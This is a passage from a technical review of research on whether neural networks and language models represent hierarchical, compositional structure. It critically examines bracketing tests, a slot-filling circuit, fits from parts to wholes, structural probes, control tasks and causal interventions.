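When the two steps were tested separately, the network answered the inner part, "a f b g c" (answer B C A), correctly every time and the outer part, "b c a f d" (answer D B C A), correctly 98.8% of the time. On 5,000 complete queries of this kind, it never gave the right answer. The released transformers also did very badly on the complete queries, although they could answer the parts.

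In 80.5% of cases the network answered D C B A, which does not fit any of the five bracketings. It could get this answer by treating g as another f, or by following a flat rule that ignores the function words and reverses the whole list. A released network whose training data contained no deliberate human-like errors also scored 0%, but most of its answers fit a wrong bracketing, with 54% being B A D C and 36% the output of a different wrong bracketing. Willkomm and colleagues caution that they classified each answer separately, so these results do not show that either network used the same structure from one query to the next.

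Query length can't explain the failure, because the network answered "a f b f c f d" perfectly. But swapping is associative, so this query gives D C B A under every bracketing, and the network could solve it just by reversing the list. The perfect score therefore shows that the network can handle seven words, three of them function words, but not that it can nest one operation inside another. Nested combinations of different functions were also fairly rare in training, so the failure may be partly due to too few training examples.

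### The bracketing test

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, designed queries to reveal how a released network groups words, and Willkomm and colleagues repeated the test on their own transformer. The grammar has the functions "twice", "thrice" and "around". "Around" puts a copy of whatever is on its left on both sides of the word on its right:

- a around b → A B A

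The hidden grammar allows "around" only one word on its right. In "a thrice around b c", it should therefore take b and leave c outside. The alternative is to take "b c" together. The outputs are:

| Query | Intended bracketing | Alternative bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| a thrice around b c | [[[a thrice] around b] c] → AAABAAAC | [[a thrice] around [b c]] → AAABCAAA |
| a around b c twice | [[[a around b] c] twice] → ABACABAC |  twice] → ABCAABCA |
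| a thrice around b a | AAABAAAA | AAABAAAA |
| a around b a twice | ABAAABAA | ABAAABAA |

The researchers sampled ten answers to each query. Whenever the two bracketings gave different outputs, the most frequent answer matched the alternative bracketing. Some less frequent answers had wrong colours or the wrong number of repetitions, so the alternative bracketing does not explain every error.

In the last two rows, the final colour word is the same as the first, and the two bracketings give the same answer. A correct answer to these queries doesn't favour either hypothesis, because both predict it. A network that always used the wrong bracketing could get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of these queries.

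Lake and Baroni's own test contained a query like this. Translated into English function words, it was "b surround b after b thrice", and their network got it right. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the first colour word:

- [a surround b] after [b thrice] → B B B A B A (intended)
- a surround [b after [b thrice]] → A B B B B A (alternative)

Across all assignments of words to colours, the network got this query right 46% of the time with the study examples in their original order and 64% of the time with them in random order (calculated from the published counts). In the original order, about a quarter of the answers fitted the alternative bracketing, and 30% fitted no bracketing.

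The old query was much easier than the new one, although Goodale and Mascarenhas call the new one a very minor variation. Both bracketings of the old query give six Bs, so the network only had to produce the right colour the right number of times. It may have been grouping the words inconsistently all along, in which case the new query only made the problem visible. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard the drop as a deep failure of systematicity, but their broader sample is better evidence of unreliability than the drop is. Of 100 random queries in the same grammar, the network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none.

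The "around" test also has limits. Willkomm and colleagues do not report checking that its study examples rule out the alternative bracketing, although they did for the chains of f and g. If the examples allow both bracketings, the network's answers are a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous grammar. A system could also produce the alternative without a tree, by splitting the query at "around" into two unnested chunks, then writing the left one, the right one and the left one again.

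### A circuit that fills slots

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) examined the internal workings of a smaller transformer trained on a simpler version of the task, in which each query applies only one function. The network got 94% of new episodes right. They searched it for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. To do this, they replaced the outputs of attention heads with average values and measured the effect on later heads.

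In one of their examples, the study examples are:

- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

The query is "A S B". The circuit works in three steps:

1. **Unbind.** Pink belongs to D, which is third in "B S D", and blue belongs to B, which is first. The output "pink blue pink" therefore becomes the pattern third, first, third.
2. **Rebind.** In "A S B", A is first and B is third, so red now goes with first and blue with third.
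3. **Produce.** The pattern third, first, third becomes "blue red blue".

This works for any colours because the network represents a word's position separately from its identity. Tang and colleagues tested this explanation with a causal intervention. They swapped the position information of the query's two words in the network's activations to see whether the output would change as predicted. The head that selects the next colour then shifted its attention from the correct colour to the other one, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the positions did not have the same systematic effect. The swap did not change every answer, probably because other heads do similar work.

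Positions are the roles and words are the fillers, much like the labelled slots in "second blue ball". The structure is flat because no slot contains another structure. The network doesn't seem to store a general idea of what S does. Linear probes identified the function from the activations no better than chance, which suggests that the network copies the pattern from the example each time. It also depends on a fixed layout, since moving the function word from second to first position reduced accuracy to chance.

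The circuit is stronger evidence than accuracy alone because it comes from inside the network and the intervention supports it. But Willkomm and colleagues point out that it covers a single function application rather than a whole grammar, and that an intervention can succeed without revealing the mechanism a network uses. The training task also never required nesting, so it is not surprising that this network lacks nested structure.

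A similar circuit in the larger networks would explain some of the audit's results. Such a circuit could easily put new words into long output patterns, on which Willkomm and colleagues' transformer scored above 93%, but it would do worse when the function word moved. It would not explain why the transformer failed when a function's output was a single colour, because the pattern "first" is no harder to follow than "first, first". Perhaps the transformer had also learned that functions always produce at least two colours. It must have had another mechanism too, because it answered queries combining f and g once with at least 89.9% accuracy when the study examples demonstrated the combination.

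### An audit procedure

These studies suggest a procedure for auditing a high score on any test of compositional generalisation:

1. **Tabulate what is new in the test set.** Ignore arbitrary names, then count which rules, combinations, rule orders and lengths also occur in training. Combinations that look new but compute the same thing as a familiar one should not count as new. Report accuracy for each category, because easy items can dominate an average. In the MLC validation set, the four kinds of query on which both of Willkomm and colleagues' networks exceeded 90% made up 74% of the total.

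2. **Vary one property at a time.** Keep the grammar and the examples fixed where possible, and check that the network can still reproduce the examples. Properties are often hard to separate. When Willkomm and colleagues increased nesting depth in six-word queries, accuracy rose from 58% to 99%. Their measure of depth also counted the joining of adjacent words, so the deepest queries were mostly plain lists of colour words.

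3. **Include items on which rival structures disagree.** Before running the test, work out what each plausible bracketing and at least one flat rule would give. Analyse items separately if the rivals agree on them. Also check that the training data or the examples support the intended answer, as Maeda and colleagues did for COGS.

4. **Compare errors as well as accuracy.** Different structures predict different mistakes, as with the attraction errors in ReCOGS. It also helps to compare networks with different training data. When the function word came first, Willkomm and colleagues' transformer usually wrote one colour for every word, including the function word. It could have learned this from the deliberate errors in its training data, but a released network trained without them made the same mistake at least as often. Woydt and colleagues recommend checking whether errors are systematic.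 A network that makes the same wrong grouping every time may be applying a consistent but unintended rule, whereas erratic answers to similar queries suggest that it has no stable rule for them.

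## Can the representation of a whole be predicted from its parts?

Tang and colleagues found their circuit by searching through the attention heads of one small network. A cheaper way to look inside a network is to collect its vector for a phrase and its vectors for the phrase's parts, then look for a function that gets from the parts to the whole. This turns the homomorphism definition into a measurement. Let r(x) be the network's vector for a phrase x with parts a and b. Researchers look for the function f that minimises the average of

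error(x) = d(r(x), f(r(a), r(b)))

where d is a distance between vectors. If the error is also small on phrases left out of the fitting, the network's vectors for phrases depend on the vectors of their parts in a regular way. Whether this is evidence for a tree depends on f.

### Which functions are sensitive to bracketing?

Suppose a network represents "second" as the vector (4, 0), "blue" as (0, 4) and "ball" as (4, 8). The table shows the results of applying three functions to two bracketings of "second blue ball" and to the phrase in reverse.

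| f(u, v) | [second [blue ball]] | [[second blue] ball] | [[ball blue] second] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, u + v | (8, 12) | (8, 12) | (8, 12) |
| Average, (u + v)/2 | (3, 3) | (3, 5) | (3, 3) |
| Weighted sum, u + 2v | (20, 40) | (12, 24) | (12, 16) |

Plain addition gives (8, 12) regardless of grouping or order, so a perfect additive fit would at most be evidence of flat composition. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry has the same limitation. The result of averaging two vectors at a time depends on the grouping but not on which part comes first, and the weighted sum in the last row depends on both.

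With a function that is sensitive to bracketing, one can compute f(f(a, b), c) and f(a, f(b, c)) and check which is closer to the network's own vector for the phrase. For a weighted sum f(u, v) = αu + βv, the two candidates are:

- f(f(a, b), c) = α²a + αβb + βc
- f(a, f(b, c)) = αa + αβb + β²c

These generally differ unless each weight is 0 or 1.

A single phrase cannot distinguish averaging in pairs from a flat rule. If the network's vector were (3, 3), averaging in pairs would favour [second [blue ball]], but a flat rule that gives the first word a weight of ½ and the other two ¼ each would also produce (3, 3). Distinguishing the two rules requires phrases of the same length with a different structure, such as [[dark blue] ball]. Averaging in pairs gives the words in that phrase weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, so no single set of weights for first, second and third position fits both phrases. The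 function f also has to be fairly simple, because a flexible enough f could recover the individual words from the vector for "second blue" and rearrange them in any order, so it might fit the wrong bracketing as well as the right one.

Many studies do not test whether a network nests phrases inside larger ones. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compares six functions, including plain and weighted addition, on two-word compounds. Two words can be bracketed in only one way, so this comparison can show how a network combines neighbouring words but not whether it nests the results.

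### Predicting phrases in a treebank

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, measured this on 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with syntax trees. They used BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are now old models. They represented each phrase by either the vector of a single summary token or the average of all its token vectors. They divided each phrase according to its tree in the treebank, so "green eggs and ham" became "green eggs" and "and ham".

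In most cases an affine function, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant vector, gave the best predictions, doing better than plain addition and usually better than a small neural network. For BERT's summary token, the left part had a weight of 12 and the right part 20, so the fit was sensitive to order. The unequal weights could also have made it sensitive to bracketing, but Liu and Neubig did not test any wrong bracketings, which might have fitted almost as well. They also note that some of their divisions are not linguistically meaningful, because they had converted every tree into a binary one.

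The raw scores overstate how accurate the predictions are. These models' vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so a prediction is fairly close to the vector of almost any phrase. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by comparing the error with the distance to a randomly chosen phrase, and the affine function still did best in most cases.

They then asked whether people consider the phrases with predictable vectors compositional. Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The phrases were idioms, such as "devil's advocate", and ordinary phrases with the same grammatical pattern and a similar frequency, such as "Baker's town". The correlations between the ratings and the predictability of the vectors ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. The annotators also chose which part of a phrase contributed more to its meaning, and the models' vectors matched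 their choices only 44 to 53% of the time, where chance was about 50%. For "noble gas", people chose "gas", but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to "noble".

Liu and Neubig infer that the models may not properly distinguish compositional phrases from idioms. Another possibility is that the predictability of a phrase's vector is a poor measure of compositionality. When the vector is an average over tokens, it is partly predictable by construction. The average over "green eggs and ham" is a weighted average of the averages over its halves, except to the extent that context changes the token vectors. The same holds for idioms, so they can pass this test as easily as ordinary phrases.

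### When is a flat sum enough?

Some studies assume a flat structure. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used 2,458 sentences labelled with three or four concepts each. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark is labelled "genre", "theatre name" and "location". They estimated one vector per label, then predicted the average sentence vector for a combination of labels they had left out by adding up the vectors for those labels.

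| Model | Cosine similarity, true labels | Cosine similarity, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the predicted and actual vectors point in the same direction. The right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 52 to 59% of the time, compared with 4 to 5% for shuffled labels. So the representation of what a sentence is about seems to be a sum of parts. But a set of labels has no order or grouping, and averaging over sentences removes much of whatever the syntax contributes, so the result doesn't show whether the representations have a tree structure.

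Similarity scores must be compared with those from shuffled labels. An untrained BERT model scored 0.988 with both true and shuffled labels. In SBERT, similarity with true labels fell from 0.94 to 0.78 between the last two layers, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a decline in compositionality. But with shuffled labels it fell further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the true labels more than doubled.

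Some tasks need no hierarchical structure because their parts, such as colour and shape, do not nest. The representation of the whole can then be a sum of the representations of its parts. If a network represents an image as a colour vector plus a shape vector, then the vectors for a red circle, a red square and a blue square determine the vector for a blue circle. *Beyond Decodability*, a study of vision models, proves that such linear representations allow perfect generalisation to new combinations from very little training data. It also finds that in networks trained from scratch, a linear probe could often read out each concept even though the representations were not additive. The additive structure arose only with highly varied training data. Large pretrained models had it for some concepts but fell short of it for others.

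Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, work out what additive systems cannot do. They study kernel models, which here means models that turn each input into a fixed vector and learn only the weights of a final linear layer. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share. Under this assumption they prove that the output for a new input is a sum of values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. With two components z₁ and z₂, the output is:

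- for training inputs, f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)
- for new pairs, f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

The term f₁₂ lets the model fit any training data whatsoever, but it is no help with new pairs. The model can therefore learn to add two hidden numbers, but not to judge whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose that A and C belong to one group, D and F to another, and that the four pairs below are new. Then

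f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

because each side adds up the same four values. If positive means "same group" and negative means "different groups", the left side should be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible.

With three components, the model can also use pairs of components it has seen in training. In one task, for example, a context signal determines which of two features decides the answer. A model can handle new pairs of features in this task as long as it has seen each context with each feature.

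Even when a sum is enough, training may not find the right one. In the addition task, the model tends to store part of each training answer in f₁₂, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. When the training set consists of all pairs in which at least one item has one of p chosen values, the answers to new pairs shrink by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S measures how strongly the representation encodes single components and is at most ½. (The formula also assumes that the hidden numbers, and the p chosen values, average zero.) With p = 1 and S = 0.4, the factor is ⅔, so the model answers about 4.7 instead of 7 for the numbers 3 and 4. With p = 3 it answers 6. The context task had a different problem. In its hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and models that relied on this shortcut got every new case wrong.

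Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar failures in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on images. Their theorem does not cover models that learn their own features or inputs of varying length, so it sets no limit on what a language model can do. The theorem is more useful for designing tests, because a network does not have to build anything more complicated when a sum can solve the task.

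### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, ask whether networks with more predictable phrase vectors also generalise better. They define the homomorphism error at layer ℓ as

HE(ℓ) = average of d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))

where Φ(e) is the network's vector for an expression e at that layer, ∘ combines two expressions, and ⋆ is a fitted function. They fit a linear function, a bilinear one (which multiplies entries of the two vectors) and a small neural network, and average the three errors.

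The experiments used small transformers trained on commands like those in SCAN, such as "jump twice then look". Modifier error concerns combinations like "jump twice", and sequence error concerns two segments joined by "then". In most experiments, the training commands had at most two actions and the test commands had five to twelve, so the tests measured generalisation to longer commands as much as to new combinations.

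The number of layers barely affected the error or accuracy. Networks trained on commands with only one action had about two to three times the modifier error of the others, and somewhat lower accuracy. An and Du also added noise by inserting meaningless words into the training commands. As the number of these words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42% and modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, while sequence error hardly changed. A curve fitted to accuracy and modifier error across these noise levels accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73).

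This result is weaker than it may sound, because the curve was quadratic or cubic and was fitted to averages for at most 16 noise levels, while accuracy varied by only about five percentage points. The noise could also have affected both quantities separately.

An and Du addressed this last problem by adding modifier error to the training loss and comparing networks trained with and without this penalty, matched by random seed and noise level. The penalty reduced modifier error (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and sequence error (p = 0.001), and increased accuracy on the test commands (p = 0.023). With only five seeds, this is modest evidence that the penalty helps.

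It is less clear why it helps. An and Du represent "jump twice" by the average of the network's vectors for "jump" and "twice", not by a vector that the network computes for the whole phrase. A function that receives both vectors can reproduce their average exactly, whether or not the network has combined them in any interesting way. Any remaining error then depends on how well the function was fitted and on the size of the vectors, and noise or a training penalty could change both.

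The measure also assumes a bracketing. An and Du's grammar specifies that "twice" attaches to the action before it, that "then" joins the segments on either side, and that the meaningless words attach to nothing. No experiment compares this grouping with another. The language doesn't need nesting, because modifiers apply only to single actions and joining action sequences is associative. Every command can be interpreted correctly as a row of unnested chunks, such as (jump twice) (look).

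### Merging tokens inside the network

The studies described so far compare vectors without intervening in the network. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) uses a causal intervention called constituent-aware pooling. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector, and the network continues with the shorter sequence. This vector is the average, sum or maximum of the originals, or the last token's activation. An automatic parser identifies the phrases. The paper argues that if the network already treats a phrase as a unit at that layer, merging its tokens should do little harm.

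They tested eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, before and after fine-tuning. Each model had to give the word that matched a definition, a synonym for a word, or a more general term (such as "animal" for "cat"). They used only items that the model got right without the intervention. The table gives the loss in percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B on definitions before fine-tuning.

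| Depth of the merged layer | Words, average | Phrases, average | Phrases, last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 94 | 89 |
| 25% | 9 | 90 | 88 |
| 75% | 4 | 75 | 40 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 62 | 2 |

Merging the pieces of words did fairly little damage here, but merging phrases did severe damage except in late layers. For Gemma and Llama, phrase merging made the output unusable, so the researchers omitted those results. The other two tasks, which used very short prompts, were more sensitive to merging. Averaging within words in the first layers eliminated nearly all of Llama3-8B's accuracy on synonyms. Fine-tuning reduced the damage, often substantially in later layers.

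Aljaafari and colleagues think composition is spread across the depth of the network. They conclude that models do not build meaning up in a strict hierarchy, with words in early layers and phrases in later ones. They think this is because training models to predict the next token rewards them for keeping token-level detail and combining it late.

Could the loss come from the disturbance itself? Merging creates vectors and sequence lengths that the model never met in training. The researchers ran three controls on fine-tuned models, but only for words:

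- Restoring the original length of the vectors changed accuracy by less than three points in most cases, so unusual vector lengths are not the main problem.
- Merging random groups of tokens cost 8 to 55 points more than merging the pieces of words.
- Repeating the merged vector to restore the number of tokens cost 46 to 91 points more than ordinary merging.

The researchers take the random groups to confirm that the damage reflects linguistic structure rather than the disturbance. The comparison shows that word boundaries matter, but the result would be the same if every merger disturbed the model and mergers within a word simply disturbed it less. The repeated vectors are no more natural an input than the shortened sequence, so they don't rule out this explanation either.

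For phrases, the last row of the table is strong evidence that disturbance accounts for much of the loss. At the final layer, the network has almost no computation left, so there is hardly any composition to interrupt. Yet averaging there still caused a drop of 62 points, compared with 2 points when the last token's activation was kept. The model predicts its answer from the prompt's final token, and averaging mixes that token with its neighbours just before the prediction. After fine-tuning, the same averaging caused a drop of only 6 points.

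The large losses in early layers are harder to explain away, since keeping only the last token was almost as harmful there. They suggest that the last token of a phrase cannot yet replace the rest. But this isn't evidence against trees in general. A network could keep a separate activation for every word and record in those activations how the words group together, and merging the activations would destroy that tree. The intervention tests for one format, in which a single vector replaces each phrase.

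### Phrases stored whole

People may store a frequent phrase such as "pick up" as a unit even though they could build it from its parts. If a network does the same, a function fitted to ordinary phrases will not fully capture the stored ones. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) looked for signs of such storage in the activation of "up". They trained a linear probe to distinguish the ordinary preposition "up" from other words, then applied it to thousands of phrases made of a verb and "up".

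In OLMo-3 7B and three small models trained on 150 million tokens of text, the probe was less confident about "up" in more frequent phrases and in phrases where the verb made "up" more predictable. The same was true in the part of the speech-recognition model Whisper that writes the transcript, but the part that processes the sound did not show the frequency effect. The researchers see a parallel with listeners, who are slower to notice "up" in very frequent phrases than in moderately frequent ones.

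However, the probe could still recognise the word easily. In the last layer of OLMo-3, its average score was 8.25 in log-odds. For a phrase one standard deviation more predictable than average, the score was about 5.5, which is still a probability above 99%. So the representations of these phrases still contain information about their parts.

The word "up" may also mean something different in "give up" than in "up the hill", which could explain the results. To test this, the researchers trained a second probe that also had to recognise "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The effect of frequency remained in all four text models, but the effect of predictability disappeared in one of the small models and reversed in another. This makes it less likely that meaning alone explains the results, but doesn't rule it out, because the activation of "up" can still vary with its meaning whatever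 the probe was trained on. A transformer also adjusts its representation of every word to the context, so a shift in the representation of "up" is not direct evidence that the model stores the phrase as a unit. The study covers only one English construction.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the leftover part more directly, but for single words in a grammatical class rather than for phrases. They split the average activation of a word used in a class, such as "walk" as a verb, into

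overall average + word + class + interaction

where the interaction is whatever remains after the first three terms. In six pretrained models, the interaction was almost absent before the first layer. By the last layer it made up 10 to 25% of the total for nouns and verbs, compared with 4 to 8% for the class term. With the word and class terms removed, a probe could still tell noun uses from verb uses 90 to 94% of the time in the two models tested.

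Much like f₁₂ in Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, the interaction is a value specific to one combination that cannot be obtained by adding values for the separate parts. It can arise even when the data are regular. Among small nonlinear networks trained on an artificial language whose words and classes combined purely by addition, many still developed a small interaction. A network can therefore treat a combination partly as a unit even when the parts fully determine how the combination behaves, so what an additive fit leaves unexplained is not by itself evidence of nesting.

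## What do probes trained on known trees show?

Fitting a function from parts to wholes tests for a tree only indirectly. A more direct method is to train a probe to recover sentences' known trees from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to recover the trees, but a probe might recover other structures just as easily.

### The structural probe

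*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the best-known version. It used dependency trees, which link words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "was" comes right after "store" but is four steps away from it in the tree and only one step away from "chef".

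Let hᵢ be the activation for word i. The probe is a table of weights B that transforms every activation in the same way, and the squared distance between two transformed words is

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B, but not the network, to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the number of steps between the words in the tree. The same B has to work for all sentences.

In "second blue ball", both "second" and "blue" link to "ball". Suppose the activations are (1, 0, 5) for "second", (0, 1, 2) for "blue" and (0, 0, 9) for "ball", and B keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

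| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| second, ball | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| blue, ball | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| second, blue | 2 | 11 | 2 |

Hewitt and Manning turn distances into a tree by connecting all the words using the smallest possible total distance. This wrongly links "second" to "blue" before the transformation but gives the correct tree afterwards.

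They tested the probe on English newspaper sentences and counted the share of correct links:

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| Probe on a network with an untrained layer | 59.8% |
| Probe on ELMo, an LSTM-based language model | 77.0% |
| Probe on BERT-large | 82.5% |

A second probe, trained to make the squared length of Bhᵢ match a word's depth in the tree, identified the tree's root word in about 90% of sentences for BERT-large. The distance probe needed at most 64 to 128 dimensions, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024.

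These results are good evidence that trained networks make dependency trees easy to recover. But a standard dependency tree for "second blue ball" is the same on the hierarchical and flat readings, because both adjectives link to the noun. The probe could recover this tree perfectly without showing whether the network treats "blue ball" as a unit.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe trained on thousands of parsed sentences might learn to parse them itself instead of reading out a parse that the network has computed. Hewitt and Manning tried to prevent this by restricting their probe to a linear transformation. Its low score with the untrained layer suggests that it can't recover a parse from just any informative vectors.

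Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check. In a control task, each word gets a random answer that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only succeed by memorising. For dependency links, a word might always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, with these results:

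| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, small neural network | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The simpler probes were more selective at little cost in accuracy, but for dependency links even the bilinear probe memorised a lot. (It predicts which word each word attaches to, so this result does not apply directly to the structural probe.)

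*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve control tasks, so they don't resemble natural language much. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's ability to memorise and how easily it can identify words from the activations.

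Another check is to test the probe on text unlike its training data. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary sentences, then replaced many words in the test sentences with invented ones while keeping the grammar the same. A variant of the structural probe, trained to predict links rather than distances, lost 15.4 percentage points on average across three models. For BERT, it still beat the best simple baseline by 20.4 points. With the original structural probe, GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next. The probes had evidently relied partly on word meaning, although a probe trained on invented words might have done better.

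### Does the network use the tree?

Even a perfect probe would not show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether BERT uses it through a causal intervention. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where the missing word should be "were" if she saw both fall, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They adjusted BERT's activations until a probe's output matched one tree or the other, then ran the rest of the network on the adjusted activations.

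Interventions using distance probes shifted BERT's predictions between singular and plural verbs, while those using a depth probe had little effect. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, probes also recovered the trees well, but the interventions gave no evidence that the model used them. The distance-probe result is evidence that BERT uses something related to tree distance. However, BERT could also choose "were" by treating "the boy and the dog" as an unnested chunk.

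Probing accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. How well a probe recovered trees from a model did not significantly predict the model's overall score, though the scores varied little, which makes any relationship harder to detect. On individual sentences from some of the hardest tests, such as those on subject-verb agreement, the probe's success or failure at finding the crucial link matched the model's success or failure on the test only 40 to 60% of the time.

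### H-Probes

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for trees using tasks where the model has to find a path through one. The prompt contains a drawing of a small tree with randomly numbered nodes, and the model must write the shortest path from one node to another, or through three nodes in order. For example, if the root is node 5 with children 0 and 3, node 0 has children 6 and 2, and node 3 has children 4 and 1, then the shortest path from 6 to 4 is 6 0 5 3 4.

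The researchers collected the activations for the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced them to the ten directions in which they varied most. They trained one probe to map these to at most five dimensions, where the distance between two nodes would match their distance in the tree, and another to find a single direction that gave a node's depth. They trained both on half of 1,000 examples, from trees one or two levels deep, and tested them on the other half.

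The table shows the best-layer results for three models trained to reason in writing before answering and three older chat models. A lower distance error is better, and a depth correlation of 1 would be perfect.

| Model | Correct paths | Distance error (mean squared) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 23% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 71% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 89% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
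| Chat, 1.8B | 3% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 18% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

Distance was much easier to read from the two models that usually solved the task, and easier when a model answered correctly. The distance probe also worked well on trees three or four levels deep, although its errors were larger. The depth probe transferred poorly, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can represent distance locally, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root.

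A simpler explanation is that the probe reads only positions in the answer. On any shortest path, the distance between two nodes in the tree equals how many places apart they are in the answer. In 6 0 5 3 4, node 6 is four steps from node 4 in the tree and four places before it in the answer. A position-only probe would therefore get the tree distances right, including on deeper trees. It would do worse when the model wrote a wrong path, because position would no longer match the tree. It also couldn't recover depth, which goes 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 along the example path.

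The probe's design even favours this flat explanation, because Dawes and colleagues used ordinary distances instead of squared ones. Ordinary distances can exactly represent a path, as a straight line, but not a node with three neighbours, such as node 0. The researchers compared the probe with one tested on shuffled nodes, but shuffling destroys the match with position as well as with the tree.

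Routes that double back can distinguish between the two explanations. Going from 6 to 2 and then to 4 gives the sequence 6 0 2 0 5 3 4, where the first 6 and the second 0 are three places apart in the sequence but only one step apart in the tree. Dawes and colleagues show a few such routes in which the activations seem to follow the tree, but they selected these examples for their quality and report no separate score for such routes.

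To test whether the models use this information, Dawes and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the activations and had the models answer again. In the 14B reasoning model, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which the activations varied most across the model's written reasoning. So the removed directions matter, but they come from the ten most variable directions of the node activations, and removing most of those could reduce accuracy whether or not they encode a tree. Removing random directions from within the same ten would be a better control. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out all confounding factors.

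They also trained new probes on two less artificial tasks. One was school mathematics problems (GSM8K), where another language model judged which earlier steps each reasoning step depended on. In the 14B reasoning model, the probes' predictions correlated with the structure derived from these judgements at 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Removing the distance directions lowered that model's accuracy on problems it had previously answered correctly by 5.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 2.7. In the 14B chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. Later steps tend to depend on longer chains of earlier ones, so some of the depth correlation could come simply from a step's position in the solution.

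The other task came from HiBench, a set of questions about hierarchies. The probes recovered depth well (correlation 0.91) but distance poorly (0.37). When the model had to find the common ancestor of two nodes, removing the probes' directions made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so overall accuracy did not change.

### Components selective for hierarchical or linear grammars

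*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* looks for the parts of a network that matter for hierarchical and for linear grammars, rather than reading out a tree. The researchers wrote nine grammars of each kind using the same English, Italian and Japanese vocabulary. The hierarchical grammars follow the language's normal rules, as in "a woman reads a chapter". The linear ones follow rules about position, such as reversing the sentence or inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word. The researchers gave six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters ten labelled examples, then had them classify a new sentence by whether it followed the rule.

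For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if the neuron's activation came from a matching sentence with the opposite answer. The estimate is

effect ≈ gradient × (activation on the matching sentence − original activation)

where the gradient says how sensitive the preference is to that neuron. They selected the top 1% of neurons for each grammar. These sets overlapped significantly more between two hierarchical grammars than between a hierarchical grammar and a linear one.

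The researchers then removed neurons by fixing them at their average activation. The table gives the p-values for the difference between removing hierarchy-selective neurons and removing an equal number of linear-selective ones.

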